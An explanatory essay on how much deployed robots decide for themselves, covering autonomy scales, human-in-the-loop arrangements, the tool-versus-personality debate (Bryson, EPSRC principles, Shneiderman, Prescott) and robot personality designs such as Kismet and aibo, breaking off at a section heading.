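# Autonomy versus bounded, tool-like behaviour in deployed robots

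## What autonomy means in a robot

A robot's autonomy is its capacity to choose and carry out actions without a person choosing or approving each one. Robots with some of that capacity now vacuum floors, move stock through warehouses, drive passengers around cities and are used in wars. The people who build, buy and regulate them disagree about how much a deployed robot should decide for itself. They also use "autonomous" in different senses, to describe a machine that navigates by itself, one that keeps learning, or one that holds a conversation.

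A hospital delivery robot is a convenient example for distinguishing these. Suppose a hospital needs to move medicines, samples and linen between its pharmacy, laboratory and wards, and can choose among four machines with the same wheels and locked drawer.

A remotely driven cart has no autonomy, however many errands it runs, because an operator in a control room watches its camera feeds and steers it down the corridor. Engineers call this teleoperation, the direct control of a robot's movements by a person at a distance. Sheridan (1989) described it as a way of extending human senses and hands through a communication link.

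A tape-following cart tracks a magnetic strip from the pharmacy to the ward and stops when a trolley blocks the way. It needs no operator and nobody approves its movements, but it has almost no choices to make.

A route-choosing robot has a map of the building. A nurse names a destination, and the robot picks a corridor, calls a lift, steers around a parked bed and takes a longer route if a fire door is shut. It cannot leave the building or take on a different kind of job.

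The last robot accepts open-ended spoken requests. A nurse tells it to tidy the supply room and bring whatever the ward is short of, and the robot has to work out what the request means, which objects it concerns and when the job is done.

The real machine nearest to this example is Diligent Robotics' Moxi, which mostly resembles the route-choosing robot. *Nurse's Mechanical Helper*, a summary of a Wired report, describes a robot with an arm and a lockable compartment. The company has deployed it in more than 25 American hospitals, according to The Robot Report's *Five years of operation shape Diligent Robotics rollout of Moxi 2.0* (2026). Diligent says its fleet has made more than 125,000 "autonomous" elevator rides, a figure The Robot Report carried in an earlier article. Yet in a caption in WHYY's *'I'm mesmerized'*, a report from a Delaware hospital, an administrator expects 200 tasks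 a day "once it's fully autonomous". Both uses of the word make sense, because Moxi already rides elevators alone but staff have had to summon it through an app. Diligent's chief executive, Andrea Thomaz, told WHYY that she wants the electronic health record to trigger the errand instead. A hospital could automate either the steering or the decision to start an errand without automating the other.

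### Five properties that vary separately

Breadth of tasks is the property people most easily mistake for autonomy. Moxi has a narrow range of tasks. Diligent described restocking and delivery as Moxi's primary function in IEEE Spectrum's *How Diligent's Robots Are Making a Difference in Texas Hospitals*. Ackerman's *Moxi Prototype from Diligent Robotics Starts Helping Out in Hospitals* described the robot's forerunner as a machine for logistical chores outside patient care. The remotely driven cart has no autonomy, but it may well have the widest range of the four hospital machines because its human operator understands almost any request.

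The need for human approval is another matter. If the robot displays a planned route and waits until a nurse presses a button, there is a human in the loop: a person must approve an action before it happens. If the robot sets off by itself while someone at a desk watches its progress with a stop button to hand, there is a human on the loop. One person can watch a dozen robots in this way but could hardly approve each turn that a dozen robots make, so economics pushes buyers from the one arrangement to the other. The watcher's job is an odd one. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating more and more posts with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". A hospital could impose either arrangement on any machine that makes choices, including the one that takes spoken requests. (The Pentagon sorts its weapons partly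 by the same test, the operator's part in selecting a target.)

A person can also help a robot remotely without steering it. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard for road vehicles, distinguishes remote driving, in which a person brakes and steers in real time, from remote assistance, in which a person supplies information or advice and the vehicle continues to drive itself. In one of the standard's examples, a driverless vehicle stops for an object that looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the cameras that it is an empty bag, and the vehicle proceeds on that advice. The standard avoids the word "teleoperation" because the literature does not define it consistently. The distinction matters to a buyer because a robot that receives remote advice twice a day may look the same in operation as one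 that a person drives for half its shift.

Programmers can write the rules by which a robot moves, or they can train a model on examples to produce a learned policy, which turns sensor readings and instructions into movements. This distinction is also independent of autonomy. A tape-following cart could use a trained neural network to keep to its strip and still have nothing to decide, while a route-choosing robot can plan every journey with a hand-written search over a map. Learning does reduce how much anyone can know in advance about a robot's behaviour by reading its rules.

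A learned policy may keep changing after the robot is deployed, or it may stay fixed. Diligent says it uses experience from its fleet to improve the robot's model in a cloud training system, then sends out the improved model in software updates. The Robot Report gives no independent measurement of the improvement. If Diligent's claim is true, a robot that a hospital tested in spring may behave differently by autumn, even though its permissions and list of tasks are the same. A supplier could instead train a model once, freeze it, and ship the same behaviour for ten years.

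Social presentation is the most visible property and the least informative about the others. Moxi's eyes do not expand what it is allowed to do, yet an executive at Children's Hospital Los Angeles called it "an integral team member" in the same statement in which he cited its 40,000 deliveries. If the tape-following cart were given a name, a voice, jokes and a memory for nurses' birthdays, it would have a robot personality, a consistent pattern of expressive behaviour that people read as character, whether a writer scripted it or a language model generates it. But it could still only go and stop. A grey cabinet on wheels, with no face or voice, that opens doors, reorders stock and decides which ward gets the last infusion pump would have far more influence over patients' care, though they would probably not notice it.

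### The scales

Engineers have tried for almost fifty years to put autonomy on a scale. The best-known attempt is *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It sets out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. Later writers condense these levels as follows.

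1. The person does everything and the computer gives no help.
2. The computer sets out all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, and always reports afterwards.
8. The computer acts, and reports if the person asks.
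9. The computer acts, and reports only if its own program selects the event for a report.
10. The computer decides and acts alone, and takes no account of the person.

A human in the loop corresponds to level 5, and a human on the loop most closely to level 6. The levels do not all measure the same thing. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how far the computer narrows a choice, levels 5 and 6 in who makes the final decision, and levels 7 to 9 only in what the person is told afterwards. A delivery robot at level 9 therefore has no more power to act than one at level 7. The scale also leaves out whether anyone can stop the robot while it is moving, which is a large omission for a machine with mass and momentum.

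The scale also treats a decision as a single step. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, broke it into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic. For the route-choosing robot, acquiring information means scanning the corridor, and analysing it might mean estimating how long the crowd at the lift will take to clear. Deciding means choosing the other lift, and acting means driving there.

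Rating automation separately for each of the four functions distinguishes machines that a single number would group together. A pharmacy robot might count the stock on every ward and forecast shortages, then wait for a pharmacist to decide what to send where before delivering it. That robot is highly automated in three functions but has little automation in deciding. The tape-following cart is highly automated in acting and in little else. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose a profile mainly by its effects on human performance, because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Designers were then to consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of its errors.

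In an exchange with fellow researcher Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed with him that such models, which are built on human information processing, may not describe what operators do in complex systems. They also agreed that the field should study real operating environments more than constrained artificial ones. The four functions are still a good checklist for describing a machine, but they are less useful for predicting how a night-shift nurse will treat it.

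SAE International's levels of driving automation are the scale the public knows best. They concern the moment-to-moment work of driving: steering, controlling speed, and watching and responding to the road. At Level 0 a person does all of it. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both, while the driver watches the road and supervises. At Level 3 the system does all the driving in normal operation, but a person must be ready to take over on request. At Level 4 the system also handles its own failures, if necessary by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop, so nobody has to be ready to take over. Level 5 is the same, but without restrictions on where or when the system can drive.

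Those restrictions are the operating domain, the written set of conditions in which a robot may act on its own, which SAE International calls the "operational design domain". One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only within a military base, only in daylight, and at no more than 25 miles an hour. Systems at Levels 3 and 4 must monitor their own limits and prevent operation outside them, but a brief change does not necessarily count as leaving the domain. A car that requires clear lane markings may use other means to cross a short faded stretch, and alert the driver to take over if the fading continues. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023) prescribes a format for describing these domains as a hierarchy of static and dynamic conditions. A hospital's version might list floors, ramps and door widths as static conditions, and crowds and moving beds as dynamic ones. A robot's autonomy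 is bounded when it has stated tasks, places, conditions and actions, and a defined fallback for when it reaches a limit.

### Why one number is not enough

SAE International warns against reading its levels alone. For simplicity, the standard combines the division of work between person and system with the operating domain in a single set of levels. An accurate description of any system between Levels 1 and 4 therefore needs both the level and the domain. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been at Level 4 for decades, while a Level 3 car on open roads in bad weather has a much harder technical job. The standard therefore treats its levels as categories and does not rank Level 4 as "better" than Level 3.

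The levels also reflect what the manufacturer intended, which no test can conclusively verify. Under the standard, a person who has fallen asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is still the one who must be ready to take over, because the level describes the role the design assigns to people, not whether they perform it.

The driving levels, applied by analogy to the hospital, do not separate the machines that differ most. The tape-following cart and the route-choosing robot would both be Level 4, since each drives itself within its domain and stops safely without help. The robot that takes spoken requests would also be Level 4 if it stayed in the building. It differs from the other two in working out its own errands, but the driving levels do not cover the choice of destination.

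Scales for general robots have the same problem. *Robotics Levels of Autonomy* (Knuhtsen, Patel and colleagues, 2025), an analysis for investors and industry, describes robots by their agency and dexterity, then places them on a single scale from Level 0, scripted motion, to Level 4, delicate work that depends on a sense of force. The boundaries between levels are based on commercial viability. The scale ranks robots by skill and leaves open what they may do without permission. "Dark factories", which run without people or lights, are at Level 0 because their robots follow a fixed program in a perfectly controlled setting. Those robots work without human approval, but they also make no choices. The definition of Level 4 would still allow an owner to require a person's consent before each delicate movement.

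"Level 4" therefore has three unrelated meanings. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the computer recommends one option and a person does the rest. On SAE International's scale, a vehicle drives unsupervised within the conditions it was designed for. On Knuhtsen and colleagues' scale, a robot can find a phone in a pocket, which was still a research problem in July 2025.

SAE International does not use "autonomous" for driving systems. It notes that robotics researchers first used the word for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, and that casual use later broadened it to cover all automation. In the strict sense, a machine that depends on outside communication for important functions is cooperative rather than autonomous. Diligent says that all of Moxi's safety and autonomy functions run on board, so the robot can finish a task without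 Wi-Fi. This is a claim to autonomy in the strict sense, but it doesn't specify how much Moxi may decide.

### Four positions

The dispute over deployed robots has four main positions. Some people want a tool-like robot that does a narrow set of tasks, pursues goals set by its user and does not present itself as a social being. Others think a robot among people should have a consistent personality, because people will then find it easier to understand, accept and live with. A third group wants a generalist robot that follows open-ended instructions across many tasks and acts on them by itself; Knuhtsen and colleagues consider its arrival inevitable. Supporters of bounded autonomy would let a robot decide for itself within a written operating domain, provided that it falls back to a safe state when it reaches the limits of that domain.

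Since the five properties vary separately, some of these positions are compatible. For example, a hospital could satisfy two camps by buying a robot with a cheerful voice and a strict operating domain. The sharper conflicts depend on questions of fact. Wide powers are less dangerous than they look if a person on the loop reliably catches the robot's mistakes; otherwise, the stop button does little more than reassure the buyer. The case for written limits depends on whether robots that have them hurt fewer people, and on whether a learned policy will stay within limits that its makers didn't program as rules. The case for personality depends on how people are affected by confiding in a friendly machine over months. All four camps also need to say who is responsible when a robot brings a patient the wrong drug: the nurse who asked for it, the hospital, the manufacturer, or the remote assistant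 who told the robot to proceed.

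## The case for robots as tools

People who want robots to be tools insist that when a hospital robot brings a patient the wrong drug, the robot is never to blame. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI, stated this position most bluntly in *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), where she argued that people should build, market and legally treat robots as "slaves, not companion peers". By slaves she meant servants that people own, and she held that a robot could be a servant without being a person.

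### Bryson's argument

In the 1990s Bryson worked at MIT on a humanoid robot that did not function. In *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, she described it to Molinsky as an armless torso with four cameras in place of eyes. Visitors told her, unprompted, that unplugging it would be unethical. In her argument, she tries to explain what was wrong with that reaction and why it matters.

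Bryson's argument starts from ownership. People design, manufacture, own and operate robots, and they determine what robots are for, either directly by programming a goal or indirectly by deciding how the robots will acquire their intelligence. Bryson accepts that an autonomous robot has its own internal motivations and makes its own decisions, but people chose those motivations and designed the decision-making. A delivery robot that chooses its own route without human approval is therefore still a tool in her sense.

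The claim that a robot's behaviour comes from the company that trained it is hard to dispute. A company that trains a learned policy chooses the examples, the training method and the release date, even if nobody there wrote a rule for any particular movement. The claim that the company controls the behaviour is weaker, because those choices can produce behaviour that it neither intended nor foresaw.

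Bryson also argues that people lose something when they treat a robot as a person, because they give it time and money they could have used elsewhere. People have limited attention for relationships, and a robot is an undemanding partner. Its owner can delete an embarrassing moment from its memory, or switch it off and go to bed. She concedes that some people might gain more than they lose from emotional involvement with a robot, just as isolated elderly people are healthier with a dog. Her evidence for a general loss came from radio, television and computer games, which she thought had likely used up people's drive to socialise. This was a conjecture about those media and had yet to be tested on robots.

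Bryson worries more about misplaced responsibility. She gives the example of an unstaffed railway station, which may sell tickets in more languages than a rural clerk could. But when the six o'clock train on a Sunday morning fails to stop, nobody is there to apologise and order a taxi to the airport. The railway company has saved a salary and lowered the service it answers for from what a reasonable person could do to what the machine can do, even though the company decides how capable a machine to pay for. A hospital would gain in the same way if it could blame its delivery robot for bringing the wrong drug. Bryson wants fault to fall where it does for other tools, ordinarily on the operator, or on the manufacturer if the product was badly made. How courts divide fault is a separate matter.

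The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people should attribute agency to anything whose behaviour they can best understand as intentional, because trivialising a sentient being is worse than being too kind to a machine. Bryson replies that kindness to machines is also harmful, because it leaves other people worse off.

She concludes that people should build and describe robots as extensions of human ability. She borrows the idea of the extended mind from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argue that a person's thinking can include things outside the head. On this view, a robot whose only goals come from its user could count as part of that user. Builders then have a duty to make robots that their owners have no obligations to. A robot's memory should be continuously backed up off-site, and its body should be mass-produced, so that nobody hesitates over whether to save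 a person or a robot from a fire. The robot should not look human if the builder can avoid it, and owners should have access to its program as well as its social interface.

Bryson objected to presenting robots in ways that lead owners to misjudge what they own. She did not rule out giving them character, and in the same chapter she imagined a smart home whose assistant has a different on-screen personality for each member of the household. She also did not require a robot to do only one job. The usual argument for narrow machines is commercial, since a specialised machine can be cheaper for its task.

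Bryson now regrets the title "Robots Should Be Slaves". She told Molinsky that an earlier paper, "Just an Artifact", had attracted little notice and that she wanted this one to get the message across. Readers took her to mean that robots could be like humans and that people should treat them badly. Bryson (2015), in *clones should not be slaves*, explained that she had assumed everyone agrees humans cannot be slaves, so the word would itself mark robots as not human. She came to see that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she dropped the line from her talks. In 2021 she added that the metaphor might now seem "insane", although electrical engineers had long used it as a technical term.

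Gregory Hampton, who teaches literature at Howard University, has an objection that changing the title would not resolve. He told Molinsky that people who treat a thing as a slave will develop the habits of slave owners, whether or not the thing is conscious. Because his concern is for the owners, the robot's lack of feelings does not answer it. The extended-mind metaphor is a better answer because it involves no master or servant. Bryson had offered it in 2010 to readers who disliked the idea of having servants at home.

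### The EPSRC principles

Bryson was also among the people who turned this view into advice for designers. In September 2010 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder of research, held a retreat on robotics with its counterpart for the arts and humanities. The participants drafted five rules, which Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), in *Principles of Robotics*, later published formally. In condensed form they are:

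1. Robots are multi-use tools. Nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are responsible agents. They should design and operate robots to comply with the law and with fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products. Their designers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Designers should not make them deceptive in order to exploit vulnerable users, and should make their machine nature transparent.
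5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

The group was correcting Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which tell robots how to behave as if they were people. Its five rules are all for the humans who design, sell and use robots. The third applies the tool view most plainly. Consumers already rely on safety marks, standards and test methods for household appliances and toys, and the group wanted the same for robots before any reached the market. On liability, Bryson (2016) wrote in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the maker of a robot should have exactly as much responsibility as the maker of a car or a power tool. A manufacturer could not escape that responsibility by arguing that its robot was a new kind of being. The group also deleted a phrase that would have let owners equip robots to defend themselves against thieves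 and vandals.

The fourth rule allows a robot to give an impression of intelligence, provided that anyone who deals with it can "lift the curtain" and find out what it is and what its maker built it to do. Boden and colleagues suggested bar codes or a public register for this purpose. They welcomed robot toys that give comfort and even a form of companionship to people who cannot keep pets. But they feared that once an owner was attached, a manufacturer could claim that the robot had needs or desires and charge the owner or the family for meeting them. They found this rule the hardest to word.

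Later writers have found the rule on deception hard to apply. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) called it a step in the right direction but wanted a more detailed account of what counts as deception. On one strict view, any robot that acts as a companion deceives, because no robot can be a genuine social actor. The rule would then forbid companion robots for vulnerable people, which the group plainly did not intend. A robot cat on a dementia ward, with a label on its underside explaining what it is, would satisfy a looser reading, but the label does little for a patient who cannot understand it.

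The group meant its rules to inform debate, not to serve as laws, but a British standard on the ethical design of robots, BS 8611, incorporates them. In 2023 Bryson claimed that the AI principles adopted by the OECD and the G20 in 2019 were essentially the same five rules, apart from the treatment of weapons and some improvements. By her account, the research council's motive in 2010 was fear that the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. The participants instead raised responsibility and deception. The academics among them agreed that the greatest moral hazard was robots' charisma and people's eagerness to identify with them.

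### High automation with high control

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, has done most to distinguish the idea of a tool from that of a simple machine such as a hammer, which makes no decisions. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he objected to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels of automation because a single scale implies that every gain in automation takes away some human control. He put the two on separate axes and argued that designers should usually aim high on both.

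His best example is a pump that gives painkillers to hospital patients. He describes four designs.

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | The patient squeezes a trigger for a dose, and a lockout prevents an overdose. | The patient squeezes a trigger, and the pump uses sensors and machine learning to choose a safe dose. |
| **Low human control** | A drip delivers a fixed amount at regular intervals. | The pump selects doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. |

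The sensors in a pain-relief pump that selects doses by itself do not measure how much pain the patient feels, and better software would not easily fix that. With a trigger, the patient can report the pain. In the simpler trigger design, a lockout of six to ten minutes between doses and a cap on the total over one to four hours protect against overdose. The more automated version fits the dose to the patient and the disease, and gives the reason when it limits the medicine. Staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with failures and review the records. Human control and automation both increase in this design because each supplies something the other lacks.

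A simple machine does not necessarily give people control over it. Shneiderman rates clocks, mousetraps and land mines low on both automation and human control. A lift is far more complicated, yet passengers choose their floor, watch their progress on a display and feel that they are operating it. Its software positions several cars according to the time of day and the passenger load, and controls when the doors may open, but firefighters can override it. In *Human-Centered AI* (2021), Shneiderman called such machines "supertools and active appliances" and predicted that they would prevail over machines presented as teammates. He also wanted every robot to have a flight recorder so that investigators could reconstruct failures and near misses.

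The pump also shows why "control" is hard to define. In the most automated design, the patient chooses when to request a dose, but the machine sets the amount and can withhold it. This arguably shifts some control over the dose from the patient to the hospital. Shneiderman acknowledges that designers still need objective measures of control and autonomy. Without them, a manufacturer can claim that almost any product that takes user input combines high human control with high automation.

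He makes exceptions for some cases of full automation and full human control. Airbags and pacemakers must act too fast for anyone to intervene, and people who play the piano don't want a machine to do it for them. Some locks should stay shut even if the owner tries to open them, like the one on a self-cleaning oven above 600°F. His usual example of excessive automation is the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX, which relied on a single sensor. Boeing left the software out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it, and two of the aircraft crashed.

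Missy Cummings, who directed a laboratory on humans and autonomy at Duke University, was unimpressed by Shneiderman's two-dimensional model. In a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald, she said that the model was not new, and that the degree of collaboration between people and machines should depend on the uncertainty in a system and the stakes of its decisions. She gave the example of nuclear reactors, where people often cannot insert the control rods quickly enough. Shneiderman also makes an exception for control rods, according to the same report, so the two differ mainly on where a designer should start. He presumes that a person should have substantial control unless the task rules it out, whereas Cummings would decide case by case. The roboticist Robin Murphy thought the model was imperfect but knew of nothing better.

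Designers still use it. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) defines excessive autonomy as high autonomy with low human control, and gives the example of trading algorithms that can disrupt a market before any trader reacts. A trader may have full authority to stop such a system but too little time to do so. Shneiderman himself lists as open problems the difficulty of staying vigilant and the loss of skills that people need when automation fails.

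Shneiderman's preference for human control also leads him to advice that many buyers would reject. Instead of a home robot that clears an older person's table, he proposes a small dishwasher in or beside the table that the person can slide plates into, because he thinks the robot would erode the person's agency. This is persuasive for someone who can lift a plate. But someone with severe arthritis might gain more agency from the robot, and it would still be a tool if it cleared the table when asked.

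### Is "just a tool" a fact?

In *Robots are not just tools* (2017), Tony Prescott, a psychologist and roboticist at the University of Sheffield, accepts that the EPSRC rules contain plenty of advice about what designers should do. But this advice builds on claims about what robots *are*, and he doubts that those claims are as obvious as they look. Most people would agree that robots are multi-use tools. In the commentary, however, they become "just tools", which rules out their being anything else as well. Yet a thing can belong to two categories at once, as a guide dog does. Prescott argues that the group turned a fact about most present robots into a statement about what robots must always be.

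Prescott separates what a robot is from what people take it to be. The rules cover the case in which robots are tools and people will see them as tools unless a designer misleads them. But people might form bonds with a robot even if its machinery is obvious. Prescott cites a 1944 experiment in which viewers attributed motives and even emotions to geometric shapes moving in a film, though nobody had deceived them about what they were watching. In a more troubling case, a robot might have some capacity to suffer while everyone went on treating it as a tool. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger has warned that engineers could build such a machine without realising it.

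Prescott concedes that most current robots are "little more than tools". He also discloses that he is a director of a company that develops companion robots, which gives him an interest in the answer but does not weaken his argument.

Bryson had already replied to objections of this kind in 2016. She wrote that the principles are meant to communicate advisable practice, not to determine what is possible. She allowed that engineers might one day be able to build a robot that suffers, and compared doing so to fitting a car with faulty brakes. On deception, she observed that people become emotionally involved with characters they know are fictional. If robots can engage people in the same way, their makers lose little by being honest about the machine. Prescott uses much the same observation to argue that honesty will not prevent attachment, which is compatible with Bryson's point.

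Bryson's reply succeeds as a defence of the rules as policy, because a designer could read each "robots are" as "build robots as" and lose nothing they need. The reply does not deal with the possibility that a robot suffers without anyone noticing. A ban on building robots that suffer works only if people can tell whether a robot is suffering, and neither Bryson nor Prescott supplies a test. A hospital choosing a delivery cart can leave that question aside, since both writers would call the cart a tool.

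### Soldiers who named their robots

Prescott's prediction that people will bond with plain machines has some support from research with military personnel. For *The Quiet Professional*, her doctoral thesis at the University of Washington, Julie Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 American bomb-disposal personnel about the remotely operated robots they used every day to inspect and disable explosives. These robots looked nothing like a person or an animal, and their whole purpose was to be near a bomb in place of a human, so they should be among the least likely robots to inspire affection.

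Armstrong's university news article, *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, describes a study of 22 men and one woman from every branch of the military. All of them defined a robot as a mechanical tool. Yet many named their robots, usually after celebrities or their current wives and girlfriends, and some painted the name on the side. When a robot blew up, they were angry at losing expensive equipment, but some also spoke of the "poor little guy" or said they had held a funeral. Some operators felt that the robot was an extension of themselves, and were frustrated when it broke down because the failure reflected badly on them.

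Carpenter reports that the personnel attributed the habit to team dynamics, time spent with a particular machine, loneliness, boredom and humour, among other things. A mock funeral can be a joke, so the rituals are poor evidence of how strongly they felt. The personnel rarely described working with robots in the terms they used for successful teamwork with people. Carpenter called the mixture of the two attitudes the Robot Accommodation Dilemma.

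Carpenter worried that soldiers who cared about a robot might hesitate to send it into danger. In interviews, the soldiers told her that the risk of losing a robot did not affect their decisions. Interviews cannot settle this, because people may not notice such an influence or may not want to admit it. The study did not measure decisions in the field, so her concern remains a hypothesis.

Bryson had already addressed attachment to robots in her 2010 defence of the tool view. She wrote that the task was to make sure most people understand that robots are machines and spend time and money on them in proportion to their usefulness, not to stop people from naming or petting them. She told Molinsky that she had an unpleasant gut reaction to a video of an engineer shoving a humanoid robot with a stick, even as she admired the engineering. By her standard, the bomb-disposal teams did well because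 they knew the robot was a machine and, by their own account, sent it to the bomb despite their attachment. The operators who felt that the robot was part of themselves were close to the model she had proposed, in which a robot is an extension of its user's mind.

The tool view cannot assume that a plain enough machine will keep its users detached. It has to rely instead on users who grow fond of a machine and still treat it as expendable. Bomb-disposal personnel have rigorous training, work in close teams and use a robot whose job is to be destroyed in their place. An isolated person at home with a talking robot has none of those supports, and only experiments on users can show whether such a person would still treat the robot as expendable.

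## The case for robots with a personality

The bomb-disposal teams grew fond of robots that nobody had designed to be likeable. Supporters of the tool view don't want that fondness to become excessive, while people who want robots to have a personality would rather use it, because people already know, without reading a manual, how to respond when a creature looks puzzled, nods or backs away.

### Social cues instead of training

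In *Role of expressive behaviour for robots that learn from people*, the MIT roboticist Cynthia Breazeal (2009) wrote that people are "ready-made experts in social interaction". A robot that helps at home will have to learn chores and preferences on the job, from an owner who knows nothing about machine learning. Breazeal contrasted the usual robot, a tool that a trained operator commands, with a partner that works alongside people. A partner has to show what it is attending to and whether it has understood.

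Kismet, a robot with an expressive face that Cynthia Breazeal's group built in the late 1990s, made eye contact and raised its eyebrows when it was ready for the other person to speak. It looked away and blinked when it began its own turn. People intuitively slowed to a pace the robot could manage, and there were fewer interruptions and awkward silences. Kismet also backed away when an object came too close for its cameras. Breazeal told MIT News that this helped the cameras a little, but that it could help more as a social cue, because people would back away too.

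Her group later recruited 18 people to teach another robot, Leonardo, a hidden rule about which foam blocks it could use to build a figure. In an earlier study with human learners, teachers had mostly taught such rules by moving permitted blocks towards the learner and forbidden ones away. The group therefore programmed Leonardo to treat each movement as evidence of whether the rule permitted the block's colour and shape. It learned the rule in 33 of 36 sessions.

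That result shows that untrained people can teach a robot that picks up their cues, but not how much the robot's own expressions helped. Other experiments give more direct evidence. People who taught Leonardo to work a control panel waited for it to look back at them before giving the next hint, and gave more help when it glanced back and forth between options. Breazeal reported that in a task with coloured buttons, nods and glances made the robot easier to understand and the work more efficient. These were laboratory sessions with simple tasks, and she was summarising her own group's work. Andrea Thomaz of Diligent Robotics co-wrote several of the teaching studies with her.

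A robot's nods and glances help only if they mean the same thing every time. Such gestures are not a personality by themselves, but a robot whose expressions stay consistent across weeks and tasks has most of what a personality requires.

### Room to adjust

In *Living with Robots* (2017), the philosophers Paul Dumouchel and Luisa Damiano argue that a companion robot must do more than follow fixed rules, such as nodding on cue. They say a social robot must have "a degree of social autonomy" and be able to modify the rules that govern its dealings with people. They have in mind machines such as robotic nursing assistants. DeLancey (2018), in a review also titled *Living with Robots*, summarises their view of these robots: they have no single purpose, make their presence felt in a way that a toaster does not, act partly by themselves and need some authority to do their jobs.

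A robot can have some social autonomy without gaining any new power over doors, drugs or money. It might stop chatting at breakfast to a man who is always grumpy then, or wait for a television programme to end before it speaks. Social decisions are harder to separate from practical ones when a robot cares for someone, because carers get much of their work done through timing and tone.

The sociologist Sherry Turkle objects that social robots are a "cheating" technology, because they give lonely or vulnerable people the illusion that someone cares about them. Damiano and Dumouchel (2018), in *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution*, reply that treating a machine as if it had a character need not involve a false belief. They imagine a friend who lends out his jigsaw with the warning that it is "a bit temperamental". He is telling the borrower to handle the saw gently and judge for himself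 when to take care, which a list of instructions would not do as well, and he can say this without believing that the saw has moods. They apply the same reasoning to emotion, which they regard as a way for two parties to coordinate their behaviour, so on their view it makes little sense to ask whether a robot's affection is genuine or fake.

DeLancey finds this absurd. A person alone by a river can be terrified of a flood, so an emotion cannot consist entirely in a relation between two parties. People also fake emotions all the time, and so do programs. He gets daily calls from "Stacey", a telemarketing program that pretends to have dropped the phone and laughs apologetically. His objection seems right about emotion, but it does not refute the jigsaw argument, because the borrower can heed the warning without believing anything about the saw's inner life. That argument has a different weakness,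 which its proponents partly concede when they accept that treating a thing as an agent will often lead people to believe it has mental states. Philosophy cannot settle whether an isolated owner will come to believe this, because that depends on the owner.

### Animals as the model

In *The New Breed*, the MIT researcher Kate Darling (2022) thinks people should compare robots with animals rather than human beings. People have long worked with animals that sense, decide and learn for themselves and have different skills from ours, as a farmer does with an ox. In an interview with Kozlov, *What Our Pets Can Tell Us About Our Future With Robots*, she pointed out that nobody expects an uncle who gets a dog to give up his human relationships. The dog supplements them, and a companion robot could do the same.

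Darling predicts that people will treat most robots as tools and a few as companions, as they have treated animals. The comparison is limited because a robot has a manufacturer, while a dog has none and gets hungry regardless of any company's interests. Darling shares the EPSRC group's fear that companies will exploit owners' attachment, and thinks owners could also lose their privacy as a result. She told Kozlov that this worries her far more than the prospect of robots replacing people.

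### Three ways to build a personality

In the simplest design, writers and animators decide on the robot's character in advance. An extraverted robot might speak first and gesture widely, while an introverted one waits for the user to begin. Nyholm (2023) notes in *Social Robots and Society* that roboticists have designed robots with each trait. A purely scripted robot learns nothing about its owner. Its lines and gestures stay fixed until the maker sends an update, and the maker can read every rule and restore an earlier version.

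A second design gives the robot internal variables called drives, and the owner's treatment of the robot changes how strongly they influence its behaviour. Kismet's expressions reflected how well it was satisfying its drives. Its software was designed to return it to a mildly aroused, slightly positive state, so when play became too intense, its face prompted people to ease off.

Sony's robot dog aibo is the best-known commercial example. A "clingy" aibo seeks people out and plays tricks on them, while a "wild" one pays them little attention, according to *aibo's personality*, a page of Sony's user guide. The company claims that an aibo's personality develops according to how its owner treats it, and may change if the owner's attitude changes or the dog gets a new toy. According to Sony's *Help Guide*, an aibo takes about three years to grow from infancy to maturity, and its tricks and the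 strength of its "desires" change during that time. Sony advises owners to praise the dog's achievements and correct its mischief. Raising an aibo requires a subscription to a cloud service, according to Sony's *Getting to know aibo*. When the product was launched, e-ChannelNews reported that the dog could also draw on data from other households with the owner's permission.

Sony's engineers set other parts of the behaviour in advance. *aibo ERS-1000 Interaction Development* (水上, 2018), a set of slides by one of them, divides the space around the dog into three zones. Within five metres the dog detects a person, within three it tries to draw them closer, and within one and a half it interacts with them. Owners can look up their dog's personality in an app, and Sony's full guide (2018) covers software updates and a procedure for restoring the dog to its default state. With this kind of design,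 the maker can in principle list the drives, read their current strengths and reset them, but it would have more trouble identifying which interactions over three years made a particular dog clingy.

In the third design, a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next, generates the robot's speech. The maker writes a persona, a set of instructions about the robot's name, manner and limits, and the software gives it to the model along with whatever the user says. The software also stores notes about the user, such as her daughter's name, her bad knee and her row with a neighbour, and adds those that look relevant to the model's input. The model usually stays fixed between updates, so the robot gets to know its owner only by accumulating notes.

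The maker can read, edit or delete the persona and the notes, but cannot predict from them how the model will combine them in a conversation that nobody anticipated. Keeping both also does not guarantee the same character, since a replacement model may follow the same instructions in a different manner. An owner could then have a robot that still remembers everything about her but no longer sounds the same.

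### Character as a guide to behaviour

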